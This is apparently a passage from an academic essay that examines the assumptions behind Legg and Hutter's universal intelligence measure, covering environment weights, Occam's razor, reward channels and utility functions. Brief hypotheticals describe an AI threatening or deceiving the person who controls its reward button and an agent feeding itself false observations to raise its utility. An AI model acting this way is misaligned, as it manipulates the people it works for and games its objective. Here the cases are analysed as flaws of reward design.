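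This is a small example of the *No Free Lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 for methods that search for the best option by trying one after another. If all possible problems count equally, all such methods do equally well on average, provided they never try the same option twice.

A second press of the buttons shows why the proviso matters. If the buttons keep their values, an agent can learn by pressing left first, then staying with left if that earned a reward and switching to right if it didn't. Its second press earns a reward in three of the four environments, whereas an agent that always presses left is rewarded in only two. If the buttons instead get fresh values before the second press, there are sixteen environments, four possibilities for each press, and the first press reveals nothing about the second. Left earns a reward on the first press in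 eight of them, and among those eight, left and right each earn a reward on the second press in four, so every agent's second press is again rewarded in half the environments.

So equal weights can separate learners from non-learners only if someone first removes the twelve environments in which the buttons change. The assumption that the world stays the same is then built into the list of environments instead of the weights.

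Hibbard's Proposition 2 extends the result to agents that act over many steps. His environments are *finite-state machines*. Such a machine is always in one of n numbered states, and a fixed table gives the next state, the observation and the reward for each action in each state. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight. Hibbard then admits only machines that never return to an earlier state. (A finite machine that runs for ever has to repeat itself eventually, so he gives these machines final states and ends the scoring by the time they get there.) If R is the set of possible rewards, every agent π has the same score, which is the plain average of those rewards:

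score(π) = (sum of all r in R) / (number of rewards in R)

The proof compares pairs of machines whose tables differ in a single entry, the reward for one action in one state. The two machines behave identically until the agent takes that action in that state, so the agent is equally likely to take it in either machine. Every machine has such a counterpart for each other possible value of the reward, so all rewards are equally likely at every step, whatever the agent does. The argument would fail if states could repeat, because an agent could learn the reward for an action in a state and take that action there again only if it was worthwhile, as the learner did when the buttons kept their values.

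Hibbard argues that the physical universe satisfies the ban on repetition. By the second law of thermodynamics, some irreversible process is always going on somewhere, so the universe as a whole never returns to an earlier state. People can still learn because similar situations tend to have similar results. Under equal weights, a table with this regularity counts no more than a scrambled one, and there are far more scrambled tables. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

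Bruce Edmonds used the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that neither the theorem nor its standard variants apply to Υ, because Υ does not weight environments uniformly. They acknowledge that a more general theorem might limit the scores of computable agents, which would suggest that their definition was too broad, but they know of no such result.

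This is enough to answer Edmonds. It also means that the measure depends on its unequal weights to separate good agents from bad ones. Legg and Hutter therefore need a reason to favour some environments over others. Keeping an infinite sum finite is not a sufficient reason for their choice, since many other weightings would do that too.

A related result shows that agents need assumptions as much as tests do. In *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) define an algorithm's bias towards a target as its average success at finding that target, minus the success of picking at random. This is a different sense of bias from favouring humans. Their example is a shopper who gets better fruit by skipping the underripe and overripe bananas. An algorithm with no bias does no better than chance, which follows almost directly from the definition. A more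 informative theorem shows that bias is conserved. It sums to zero over all targets of a given size, so an algorithm that beats chance on some targets must do worse than chance on others. They also show that hints can rarely make up for a lack of bias. If one item in 100 is the target and the algorithm has no bias towards it, at most 2% of the possible sets of hints can raise its success rate to one in two.

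"Unbiased", then, cannot mean free of all assumptions about what problems are like. Agents succeed by making assumptions, so any test rewards those whose assumptions suit its environments, and Υ rewards those that assume simplicity.

### The case for Occam's razor

Legg and Hutter defend that assumption from the agent's point of view. Many hypotheses about the environment fit everything the agent has observed, so it needs some other basis for choosing between them. The usual one is Occam's razor.

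They illustrate this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues it with 10, because the k-th number is 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next value is 58. One can rewrite it as:

2k + 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4)

The second part is zero for the first four numbers and 48 for the fifth. Replacing the 2 in front of the brackets with another multiplier can make the fifth number anything. The first four numbers are therefore no evidence for 10 over any other fifth number, and people choose 10 because its rule is simpler.

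Legg and Hutter then point out that 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, and take this to show that using Occam's razor "is considered the intelligent thing to do". They say much the same of Raven's progressive matrices, a test in which people choose the shape that best continues a pattern. Testers often use it when they are worried about cultural bias.

This appeal fits badly with a later part of their paper, where they reject a proposal to assess machines with established human tests, partly because those tests are "highly anthropocentric". If IQ tests are too human-centred to measure machines, their marking schemes are weak evidence about intelligence in general. A more ordinary explanation for marking 10 as correct is that people who write sequence questions usually generate the sequence from a simple rule. If test-writers drew their formulas at random from fourth-degree polynomials,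 someone who always gave the simple answer would nearly always be wrong.

Legg and Hutter's other main example is a game with twenty $10 notes. A questioner points to each note in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note after answering yes and loses it after answering no. By the thirteenth round any sensible player has learned to say yes, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot a player who says yes in that round. A dim player who has not noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in doing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, and that a test should reward correct use of Occam's razor on average, even if it sometimes leads to disaster. They weight environments by simplicity so that their test does this.

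The example distinguishes intelligence from luck, but it does not show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Agents that prefer simple hypotheses do well on Υ because Υ gives the most weight to environments in which such hypotheses are correct, so their high scores are not evidence for the preference.

Dominitz and Manski reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague, note that people interpret it in very different ways, and suspect that superintelligent machines might too. They know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely than complex ones. In their view, scientists find both simplicity and complexity, as when particles combine into galaxies and organic molecules into mammals.

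Some of this criticism does not apply to Υ. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine, so the problem is that the choice is arbitrary, not that the measure is vague. The galaxies are not a clear counterexample either, because Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a rule, not the variety of what the rule produces. If a short set of physical laws generates galaxies and mammals, the universe is simple in this sense. But an agent has to deal with a particular kitchen or stock market, not the whole universe, and specifying that kitchen or market may take a very long description. Dominitz and Manski's main objection still holds. Legg and Hutter show that people reason as if simple hypotheses were more likely, but give no independent evidence that such hypotheses are more likely.

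Dominitz and Manski also report a more careful defence, by Tom Sterkenburg in 2025, based on the mathematics of machine learning. Sterkenburg treats simplicity as a means to an end. Roughly, a learner that chooses from a restricted range of hypotheses has a better guarantee that what fitted its old data will also fit new data. The argument does not assume that the truth is simple. It may justify an agent in preferring simple hypotheses whatever environment it is in, but it does not follow that a test should consist mostly of simple environments.

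Dominitz and Manski describe two rules from decision theory that use no weights. *Maximin* judges an option by its worst possible result. *Minimax regret* judges an option by its largest regret, which is the gap between what the option achieves and the best achievable result in the same situation. They present these as rules for making decisions, not as measures of intelligence, and neither would work as a measure over all computable environments. Under maximin, every agent would score 0, because some environment never gives any reward.

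Comparing agents by their worst-case regret also produces a tie. Consider environments that give a reward of 1 for a secret code of twenty button presses and nothing for any other sequence. With two buttons there are about a million codes, and every agent has at least one that it enters with a probability of no more than one in a million. In the environment with that code, the agent's regret is at least 0.999999. Longer codes bring the regret arbitrarily close to 1, so all agents have the same worst case. Avoiding this tie would require restricting the list to realistic environments. Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence is largely the ability to draw up a realistic list of possibilities, but they admit that this leaves open what "realistic" means.

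### How much of the score simple environments decide

Hibbard has a different complaint about the use of Occam's razor. In the theory of prediction from which Legg and Hutter took their weights, the predictor looks for programs that reproduce what it has seen, so programs are answers, and shorter ones are better. In Υ, programs are questions for the agent, and longer ones are harder, so one could argue that they should count for more. Hibbard kept this remark in the published paper although reviewers had discouraged it.

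Legg and Hutter partly reply to this by pointing out that complexity is not the same as difficulty, since an enormously complex environment that always gives the full reward is easy for everyone. This shows only that length is an imperfect guide to difficulty, not that hard questions have enough weight in Υ.

Alexander (2019) objects in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those of 100 bits or fewer. However, complex environments can carry a lot of weight as a group. For example, an agent might work repeatedly through 1,000 pairs of buttons, with a fixed list that determines which button in each pair gives a reward. If the general rules take 50 bits and the list takes 1,000, a single environment of this kind weighs about 2^(−1,050), which is negligible. But there are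 2^1,000 possible lists, and together their environments weigh at least 2^(−50), as much as one 50-bit environment. The first time through, no agent can do much better than chance on average, because the lists count about equally and the No Free Lunch argument applies. From the second time on, an agent with a good memory can collect every reward. Coping with complicated environments therefore does raise an agent's Υ, provided they belong to a family with a short general description.

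Even so, problems with short descriptions carry most of the weight, which can put humans at a disadvantage. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) observe that a very simple program can do better than the smartest human in many simple tasks, so totals under such weights would rank simple programs higher. Hibbard adds that a few lucky early actions in simple environments can give a weaker agent a lead that a stronger agent cannot make up elsewhere. If these effects are large, the preference for simplicity is a bias against humans. The problem also affects tests in practice. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), a Spanish master's thesis, reports that a generator based on these weights has almost no chance of producing an environment that requires higher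 cognitive abilities.

One remedy is to leave out the simplest environments. Hibbard's limits on the size of environments do this, and because they leave a finite list, the weights can even rise with complexity. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call a minimum complexity "clearly an arbitrary choice". They also mention defining an agent's intelligence as the highest complexity at which it still does significantly better than chance. In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter did, and propose a test that adjusts its difficulty to the agent. Such a test removes the need to decide in advance whether simple or complex environments matter more.

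Alexander proposes replacing the weighted sum with an election between two agents. Each environment counts as a vote for whichever agent earns more reward in it. Because there are infinitely many environments, a simple count doesn't work, so the rule has to specify which sets of environments are large enough to win. A mathematical object called a *free ultrafilter* does this consistently. It comes close to treating environments equally, because no finite group of them, simple or otherwise, can affect the result.

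But this still requires a choice between groups of environments. If one agent does better in all the even-numbered environments and the other in all the odd-numbered ones, the choice of ultrafilter determines which agent wins, and nothing in the theory settles that choice. Free ultrafilters exist, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can exhibit a concrete one. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different electorates may measure different types of intelligence.

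### Weights taken from the world

If a measure has to favour some environments, it could favour those that resemble the world agents live in. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think the usual weights fail badly at this. On most reference machines, an environment drawn at random has almost no chance of containing other agents, so they compare using these weights to evaluating agents for Mars. Yet dealing with others seems to be what sets people apart. They cite research in which chimpanzees and human children had similar abilities with space, quantities and causes, but the children had better social skills.

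They reject copying human surroundings. They write that adding realistic three-dimensional physics would be "anthropocentric" and would not guarantee the presence of other agents. A simulated preschool, which other researchers had proposed, would depart from their aim of defining intelligence without centring it on humans, and would be useless far beyond the human level. They instead propose the *Darwin-Wallace distribution*, named after the two discoverers of natural selection.

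It begins with an environment that has room for m agents, drawn with probability 2^(−K), and m agents drawn in the same way. All the agents have equivalent bodies, so only their behaviour matters. At each step an agent may die, with a probability that depends on its average reward so far, R, which lies between −1 and 1:

d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

Here δ and ε are small numbers that someone has to choose. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, an agent with the best possible average has a 1% chance of dying at each step and one with the worst has an 11% chance. New agents replace the dead. From time to time a new environment also replaces the old one while the agents stay, which prevents them from surviving by specialising in a single setting. After i steps, successful agents have become more common than they were at the start. The probability of an environment μ together with its population is then:

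p_i(μ, π₁, …, π_m) = 2^(−K(μ)) × q_i(π₁) × … × q_i(π_m)

where q_i(π) is the probability of finding agent π after i steps. Testers would place the agent they want to measure among such populations. The larger i is, the more capable its company.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is uncomputable and involves many free choices. It needs two reference machines, one for environments and one for agents, as well as values for m, i, the death rate and the rate at which environments change. They also note that some single reference machine would, in theory, produce approximately the same weights. Their proposal is therefore a reasoned way of choosing a machine, but it does not remove the need to choose one.

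Whether such weights are human-centred depends on which features of the world they reflect. Weights based only on physics, like Hibbard's preference for numerical environments, need not favour people over crows or robots. They would disadvantage a mind built for quite different physics, so they are centred on our universe rather than on humans.

That holds only if "our world" means physics in general. Most of the universe is nearly empty space, so a fair sample of its regions would test very little. Anyone who draws environments from the real world will probably choose the places, sizes and speeds at which animals like us operate, and the human element would come from that choice. A bacterium and a galaxy-wide computer would also exist in our universe, but under very different conditions.

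The populations in the Darwin-Wallace distribution contain no humans and use no human language, and nothing in the distribution requires an agent to resemble a person. But it gives extra weight to social ability, the area in which people outdo chimpanzees. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues justify this by saying that intelligence evolved through interaction with other living things. This is plausible for animals on Earth, but it does not show that a mind with a different history needs social ability to be intelligent. The weights may therefore favour humans even though no one designed them to.

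It is also unclear whether environments that could never occur should count. Alexander imagines a world chess champion trapped on the sinking Titanic, who will certainly never play again. Alexander still counts the champion's skill as part of their intelligence, but grants that one could reasonably decide otherwise. If unrealisable environments count, a measure fitted to our universe leaves out part of what an agent can do, though this does little harm if the purpose is to predict how a machine will perform here.

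Hibbard concludes that a formal measure is useful because of the way its weighting "abstracts from our world". Abstracting means keeping some features of the world and dropping others. His No Free Lunch result limits how much one can drop, because the environments must keep enough regularity for the past to be a guide to the future. That minimum favours agents that learn, whether or not they are human. Any further feature, such as numbers, solid objects or other agents, needs a separate justification.

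## What is assumed when a goal becomes a reward number

Each environment that Υ weights also sets a task, because it determines what earns reward. Legg and Hutter chose reward by ruling out the alternatives. An agent needs some goal, because without one its intelligence could not be observed and would have no practical consequence. A tester could build the goal into the agent, but then each agent would have only one goal. A tester could also explain the goal in words, which works for people. But Legg and Hutter thought this assumed too high a level of language, and explanation does not work well even with dogs. So they gave the environment a separate channel for reward, which works like treats in animal training.

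In a narrow sense, a dog in training always has the same goal, to get treats, but a trainer can make that goal require sitting, fetching or solving a puzzle. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the word "reward" to research on animal behaviour. Legg and Hutter acknowledge a drawback of this method, that an agent has to learn what the task is before it can solve it, so the score mixes the two abilities. A rat that fails in a maze may be bad at mazes, or it may not have realised that the food was for reaching the end.

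### What the reward channel takes for granted

The method works only on an agent that wants the reward. The coin game measures how well a player predicts coins only if the player cares about winning them. A bored player, or a program pursuing its own goal, will collect little reward however capable it is.

The reward channel also reduces success to one number. Good performance in one respect and bad performance in another must be combined into that number, so somebody has to settle the trade-offs beforehand. The designer of a robot taxi, for example, has to decide how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety.

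The goal also comes from outside the agent. Orseau (2014), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, objects that AIXI relies on rewards that a "teacher" must define. Orseau therefore does not consider AIXI fully autonomous, and suggests that it is an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent.

Legg and Hutter concede much of this. They write that reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that the universe "does not have any notion of reward for particular agents". In people the interpretation is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. But Legg and Hutter could not move it inside the agent, because an agent that controlled its own rewards would always give itself the maximum, rather like a person taking drugs. They admit that it would be more accurate to add a third component, a goal system, which would judge the state of the environment and hand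 out rewards accordingly. For simplicity, they made the goal system part of the environment. Genewein and colleagues come a little closer to this framework by listing environments and reward functions separately, but they still measure success by expected total reward.

When the goal system is included, Υ counts every way of getting the reward number as success. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch imagines an AIXI that receives a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. It may learn to help Bob, but it may also learn to threaten or deceive him, or to find someone else to push the button. All of these raise its score, even if whoever installed the button only wanted it to help Bob.

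### Which goals a reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a number that the agent receives. If he is right, any goal can be expressed through a reward channel.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this for the kind of reward that engineers normally use, which depends only on the agent's latest step. They imagine that Alice has to convey a task to Bob, a learning agent, through rewards alone, and they show that for some tasks she cannot. Their simplest interesting case has two situations and two actions, and can be pictured as a walk through two rooms, each with a left and a right button. Alice wants Bob to press a different button in each room, but doesn't mind which button he presses first.

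Let left and right pay a and b in the first room, and c and d in the second. Bob's totals are then:

| | Left in second room | Right in second room |
|---|---|---|
| **Left in first room** | a + c (bad) | a + d (good) |
| **Right in first room** | b + c (good) | b + d (bad) |

The two good totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two bad ones. The good totals therefore cannot both be higher than both bad ones, whatever numbers Alice chooses. If the reward may depend on the history, Alice can solve this by giving a reward of 0 for the first press, and 1 for the second if it differs from the first.

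Abel and colleagues found that such tasks are not rare. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, single-step rewards could not express some of the sets, and they could express a smaller share as the acceptable policies became less alike. This limits the usual engineering format but not Υ, because Legg and Hutter allow the reward to depend on everything that has happened so far. Their environment that rewards an agent for changing its action works like the two rooms.

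Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories, where a history is a record of what the agent observed and did. Four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

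| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy both matter, and nobody can compare them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | An apple beats a banana, a banana beats chocolate, and chocolate beats an apple |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into A and B, with the same odds, does not change which is better | Do as much as possible while keeping an average within a limit |
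| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | No chance of losing a life is worth any amount of money |

If preferences meet all four, there is a *utility function* u that gives each history a number, and the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher expected utility. Turning this into a reward is easy. At each step, the agent receives the change in utility:

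reward for the latest step = u(history including that step) − u(history before it)

If the utility goes from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.7, the rewards are 0.2 and 0.5, and they add up to the final utility. So the four conditions are enough for a reward that depends on the history.

A single-step reward needs a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. Under this condition, putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utility by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. An early step can make the rest matter less, but it cannot reverse the order of two continuations. Alice's goal violates this condition because pressing left in the first room makes right the better choice in the second, and pressing right makes left better.

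Some goals cannot be expressed even by a reward defined over histories. Suppose an employer wants a guard who would refuse a bribe, and nobody ever offers one. An honest guard and a corrupt one then produce identical histories, so they earn identical rewards. Abel and colleagues give a simpler version of this case, in which two policies differ only in a situation the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that preferences are over what happens, not over what the agent would have done. People do care about character in this sense, so the assumption leaves out some goals they have. A test can recover some of these goals by including environments in which someone offers the bribe.

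### Reasonable goals that break the conditions

Completeness is the condition that people most often doubt on moral grounds. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can encode a goal only if all the values involved are comparable. A designer who uses a reward number therefore has to decide how much justice a given amount of mercy is worth, even if there is no correct answer.

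*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) raises a different objection, based on biology. Many of an animal's drives set a minimum to meet rather than a quantity to maximise, and such goals can violate the independence axiom. Suppose an animal should have as many young as possible, provided that it does not lose energy on average. Plan A yields 10 young and costs 1 unit of energy, while plan B yields 2 young and breaks even. B is better because A loses energy. Now suppose that under either plan there is an even chance that the animal will rest instead, which yields no young and gains 1 unit of energy. A then averages 5 young and breaks even, while B averages 1 young and gains half a unit. Neither plan now loses energy on average, so A is better, a reversal that no utility function can produce.

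The objection is mathematically sound, but it assumes the limit applies to an average. An animal that starves gets no benefit from having been well fed on average. If the limit applies to each life, a reward defined on histories can approximate it by giving no reward once the energy has run out. This still only penalises starvation heavily rather than forbidding it absolutely.

Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that real numbers cannot accurately measure goals in which one thing outranks any quantity of another, because enough copies of any positive amount, however small, will exceed any other amount. Alexander concludes that traditional reinforcement learning, which uses real-number rewards, will probably not lead to AI with general abilities. The difficulty affects Υ even if that forecast is wrong. A designer could assign a reward of 1/2 to saving a life and 1/4, 1/8, 1/16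 and so on to successive coins, so that no number of coins is worth a life. But an agent would still give up a 1% chance of saving the life, worth 0.005, for the first coin, worth 0.25.

One remedy is to send the agent several reward numbers instead of one. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that several single-step rewards can together pick out any set of deterministic policies, including the set that Alice wanted. But Legg and Hutter wanted to rank all agents on one scale, which would require combining the rewards into a single number again.

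The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in many experiments that people often violate the four conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's behaviour is a separate matter from their goals. That is fair, but it means that their theorem describes ideally consistent goals, which people may not have. Biological evidence also suggests that a single reward number is not a very good description of human motivation. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* cites findings that individual dopamine neurons, long thought to broadcast a single reward signal, respond to different features of a situation.

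### Scoring histories with a utility function

A more radical change is to drop the reward channel and score the history directly, which would remove the need to assume that the agent wants a reward. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, an online post, proposes restating Υ with utility functions and averaging over them according to their complexity, so that a tester need not know which one an agent has.

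The tester would still need another way to connect the agent with the goal. Heinisch notes that reward is a special case of utility, in which the utility function u adds up the rewards in the history, but that a utility function has to be known ahead of time. Heinisch calls this a "strictly harder problem". If agents know nothing about the utility function used to score them, their scores mostly reflect luck. Averaging over many such functions doesn't help, because the average is also a utility function that the agents know nothing about. The tester must either explain the function, which requires the language that Legg and Hutter did not want to presume, or find out what the agent already wants.

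A commenter on the post objects that preferences are about the state of the world, which an agent cannot fully observe. A history contains only the agent's actions and observations, so an agent that feeds itself false observations can reach a high utility without changing anything else. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* calls this the ontology problem. It also describes a "degeneracy problem", in which very simple agents are optimal for some utility functions. One such function would give 1 to every history in which the agent always presses left. An agent with that function built in needs no model of the world, while an agent with a reward channel would at least have to discover that pressing left is rewarded.

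Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the full mathematics for an AIXI that maximises a utility function. Environments produce only observations, and the utility need not be a sum of rewards over time. This requires new choices, the first of which is to make the utility function *continuous*, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference. Without continuity there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. It should press eventually, but it would always get more by waiting one more step. Continuity also keeps utility bounded. This matters because de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proved under some further assumptions that if the utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every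 policy is undefined.

They also have to decide what to do about histories that stop. Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses give predictions for a while and then give none. One can take this literally, as a chance that the agent dies, or treat it as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter have an example in which a safe action pays 1 and a risky action pays 2, but half the time the risky action ends the interaction before it pays. The first payment counts for a half, the next for a quarter, and so on. The pessimistic version of the ignorance view assumes the worst continuation possible, which here is a payment of 1 at every later step, because the environment has no smaller payment. The two policies then have these values:

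| | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Silence means death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Silence means ignorance, so assume the worst | 1 | 4/3 |

The better policy depends on whether silence is interpreted as death or as ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that silence tends to coincide with death, but they also say that treating it as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. With ordinary rewards the choice rarely matters, because 0 is usually among the possible rewards, so the worst continuation is worth the same as death.

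### Agents that want only to know

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) removes the teacher by giving the agent a single permanent goal, to explore its world as well as possible. The agent otherwise works like AIXI, but it values what it learns instead of reward.

"What it learns" has more than one definition. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compare three, including these two:

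- surprise = −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to what it observed
- information gain = uncertainty about the hypotheses before the observation − uncertainty after it

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses and 0 when only one is left. Suppose an agent has two such hypotheses, and flipping a switch will show which is true. Flipping it yields 1 bit of surprise and 1 bit of information gain. Next to the switch is a screen that shows one of 256 equally likely patterns, chosen at random at every step. Watching the screen yields 8 bits of surprise per step indefinitely, but no information gain. An agent that seeks surprise will therefore keep watching the screen and never flip the switch.

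Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, adopted information gain as their agent's goal. They proved that the agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids traps it could not escape.

Orseau proposed an agent, but a tester could turn the idea into a measure. Information gain depends only on the history and the starting weights of the hypotheses, so the tester could calculate how much an agent's history would teach an ideal observer and use that as the agent's score. The test would need no reward and no knowledge of what the agent believes, but the tester would have to choose among definitions of knowledge instead of choosing a reward. The reference machine, which in Υ determines how much each environment counts, would also determine the starting weights, and hence what counts as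 learning something.

A more basic drawback is that this limits every agent to one built-in goal, which is why Legg and Hutter had rejected built-in goals. An engineer who learns enough about a river to dam it, then stops studying it and builds the dam, would get no credit for the dam. Curiosity is useful for nearly any goal, so a test of exploration would probably pick out many capable agents, but few people would say that intelligence is only exploration. The goal is also not obviously more neutral than reward, because humans are unusually curious animals and a measure that counts only curiosity might favour them.

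### Theorem, convention or human bias

Bowling and colleagues' theorem supports part of the reward format without reference to people. If an agent's goal consists of preferences over histories, and those preferences meet the four conditions, a reward on histories can express the goal, whether the agent is a person, a crow or a machine. The conditions are demanding, but they don't favour humans, who often violate them.

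The theorem shows that some reward function matches the goal, but it does not justify sending the rewards to the agent one number at a time and expecting the agent to pursue them. This reward channel is an engineering convention borrowed from animal training, and it favours agents that learn from numerical feedback. People can learn this way, but reinforcement learning programs are built solely to do so. A language model that can do a task described in a sentence may do poorly if it receives only a stream of numbers. Instructions in words would help people and language models much more. Any bias in the reward channel is therefore mainly towards reinforcement learners, and it may even put humans at a disadvantage.

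The theorem also does not determine how large the rewards should be. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language and say that rewards get their meaning from the preferences they express. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and halving every reward in an environment leaves the goal unchanged. But Υ adds up rewards from different environments, so halving the rewards in one environment also halves what it can contribute to the score. Someone therefore has to decide how much each goal should count.

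## Whether there is a neutral way to weight goals

Legg and Hutter regard the weighting of tasks as one of the central problems in building an intelligence test. They call a rival proposal, the Turing Ratio, incomplete because nobody had worked out which tasks it should contain or how important each one is. Their own measure settles the matter mechanically. A goal is part of an environment's program, so its weight depends on how many bits it takes to write down the goal together with the world it belongs to. Roughly:

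K(world with goal) ≈ K(world) + K(goal, given the world)

The last term is the number of extra bits needed to specify the goal once the program for the world is given. Among goals in the same world, only this term differs, and each extra bit halves the goal's weight.

A goal has a short description if the world's program already keeps track of whatever the goal is about. In a simulated kitchen whose program only moves atoms, "make a cup of tea" is hard to specify, though it is only five words in English. To reward an agent for making tea, the program has to identify a cup and tea from the positions of atoms, and accept mugs and lemon but not soup. That could easily take thousands of bits. "Keep as many atoms as possible in the left half of the room" takes about a line of code, because every atom already has a coordinate. Hardly anyone would want that, but if it is 10,000 bits shorter, it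 gets 2^10,000 times as much weight as making tea. In a video game whose program has a variable for tea, the tea goal would be short as well.

Some goals take less space to specify in code than in English. For example, three brief instructions that shift and combine the bits of a number can generate an endless series of random-looking numbers. Making it the goal to predict each number adds little code to the program. Explaining that goal in English takes a paragraph, and few people could pursue it without a computer.

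The weights in Υ do not follow human interests, at least on ordinary reference machines. Skill at human tasks can still count, because complicated goals can carry weight as a group if a short rule describes the whole family. But it is hard to see why having shorter code should be the neutral standard for how much a goal matters.

### Counting every goal equally

An alternative is to give every goal the same weight, but the result depends on how we divide up the possible outcomes. Suppose a robot can end the day in the hall or the kitchen, and each goal is to end up in one particular place. There are two goals, and the kitchen goal has half the total weight. If we instead divide the kitchen into nine cells, there are ten goals, and the kitchen goals together have nine tenths of the weight, although the house is the same.

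How finely outcomes are divided can change which of two robots scores higher. Suppose robot A can reach only the hall, while robot B can reach any spot in the kitchen but can't get into the hall. If the hall and the kitchen count as one goal each, each robot achieves half of the goals. If the kitchen is divided into nine spots that each count as a goal, A achieves one tenth of the goals and B nine tenths. Dividing the hall instead would put A ahead.

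Richer goals do not solve this problem. If each outcome receives its own random reward, the best outcome is in the kitchen half the time under the first division and nine times in ten under the second. The same problem arises in philosophy with the principle of indifference, the rule that one should treat possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its answers depend on how one lists the possibilities.

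Equal weights would be neutral only if there were a natural way to divide outcomes into goals. If a kitchen is divided by square metres of floor, a bare patch counts as much as the stove. If it is divided by the positions of single atoms, nearly all goals describe arrangements that no person or machine could bring about, and every agent scores close to zero. A third option is to separate only the outcomes that an agent can tell apart, but this division depends on the agent. A dog would presumably divide the kitchen by smell, and a person by what people do there. Human testers are likely to use the human division without noticing that they have chosen one, and equal weights would then favour agents that are good at the things people distinguish most finely.

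Some comparisons don't depend on how we divide the house. If a third robot can reach everything B can reach, and the hall as well, it does at least as well as B under every division. The division affects the ranking only when each robot can reach something the other can't.

All of this assumes that the robot knows its goal. In that case, equal weights give a fairly sensible measure: the share of outcomes that an agent can bring about on request. They are much less useful if the robot has to infer the goal from rewards. If a reward is equally likely to be in any of ten places, a robot that never checks the same place twice needs 5.5 visits on average to find it, whatever order it follows. This is another example of the No Free Lunch theorem. The robot could search intelligently only if some places were more likely than others to hold the reward.

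Research on "zero-shot" reinforcement learning, in which an agent must act as soon as it receives a description of the reward function, supports the difference. Researchers usually test such agents by drawing reward functions from some distribution and reporting average performance. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) explains that an agent can prepare usefully even for "white noise" rewards, in which the reward in one situation gives no information about the reward in another. The agent can learn facts about the environment that hold whatever the rewards are, such as that the sink is two steps from the stove, and use them once it learns where the reward is. But white noise still has the problem of division, because an area divided into nine cells has nine independent chances of containing the highest reward.

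### Favouring simple goals

Weighting goals by simplicity, as Υ in effect does, reduces this problem. Suppose "the hall" and "the kitchen" take 5 bits each to specify, and singling out one of the nine cells takes 4 more. Each cell then has 1/16 the weight of the whole kitchen. Adding the nine cells raises the kitchen's share of the total from 50% to about 61%, rather than to 90%.

However, the 5 bits and the 4 bits depend on the reference machine. On a machine with a short instruction for every cell and none for the hall, the kitchen would have nearly all the weight. Limiting the size of the machine would rule out some rigged choices, but it would also rule out machines that suit people. For a goal about tea to have a short description in a world of atoms, the machine would need a built-in way of recognising cups and tea, and that takes a lot of information. A small machine therefore almost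 certainly gives ordinary human goals long descriptions.

The usual argument for simplicity, Occam's razor, is also weaker for goals than for worlds, because it is a rule for choosing between hypotheses. If an agent has to infer its goal from its rewards, each possible goal is a hypothesis, and the razor applies as well as it does to any other. But a goal that the agent has been told is not a hypothesis, so the simplicity of "press left" does not make it more likely to be true than "make tea". In the decision theory that Dominitz and Manski describe, the decision maker starts with a specified welfare function and is uncertain only about the state of the world, so the theory neither needs nor supplies a weighting of goals.

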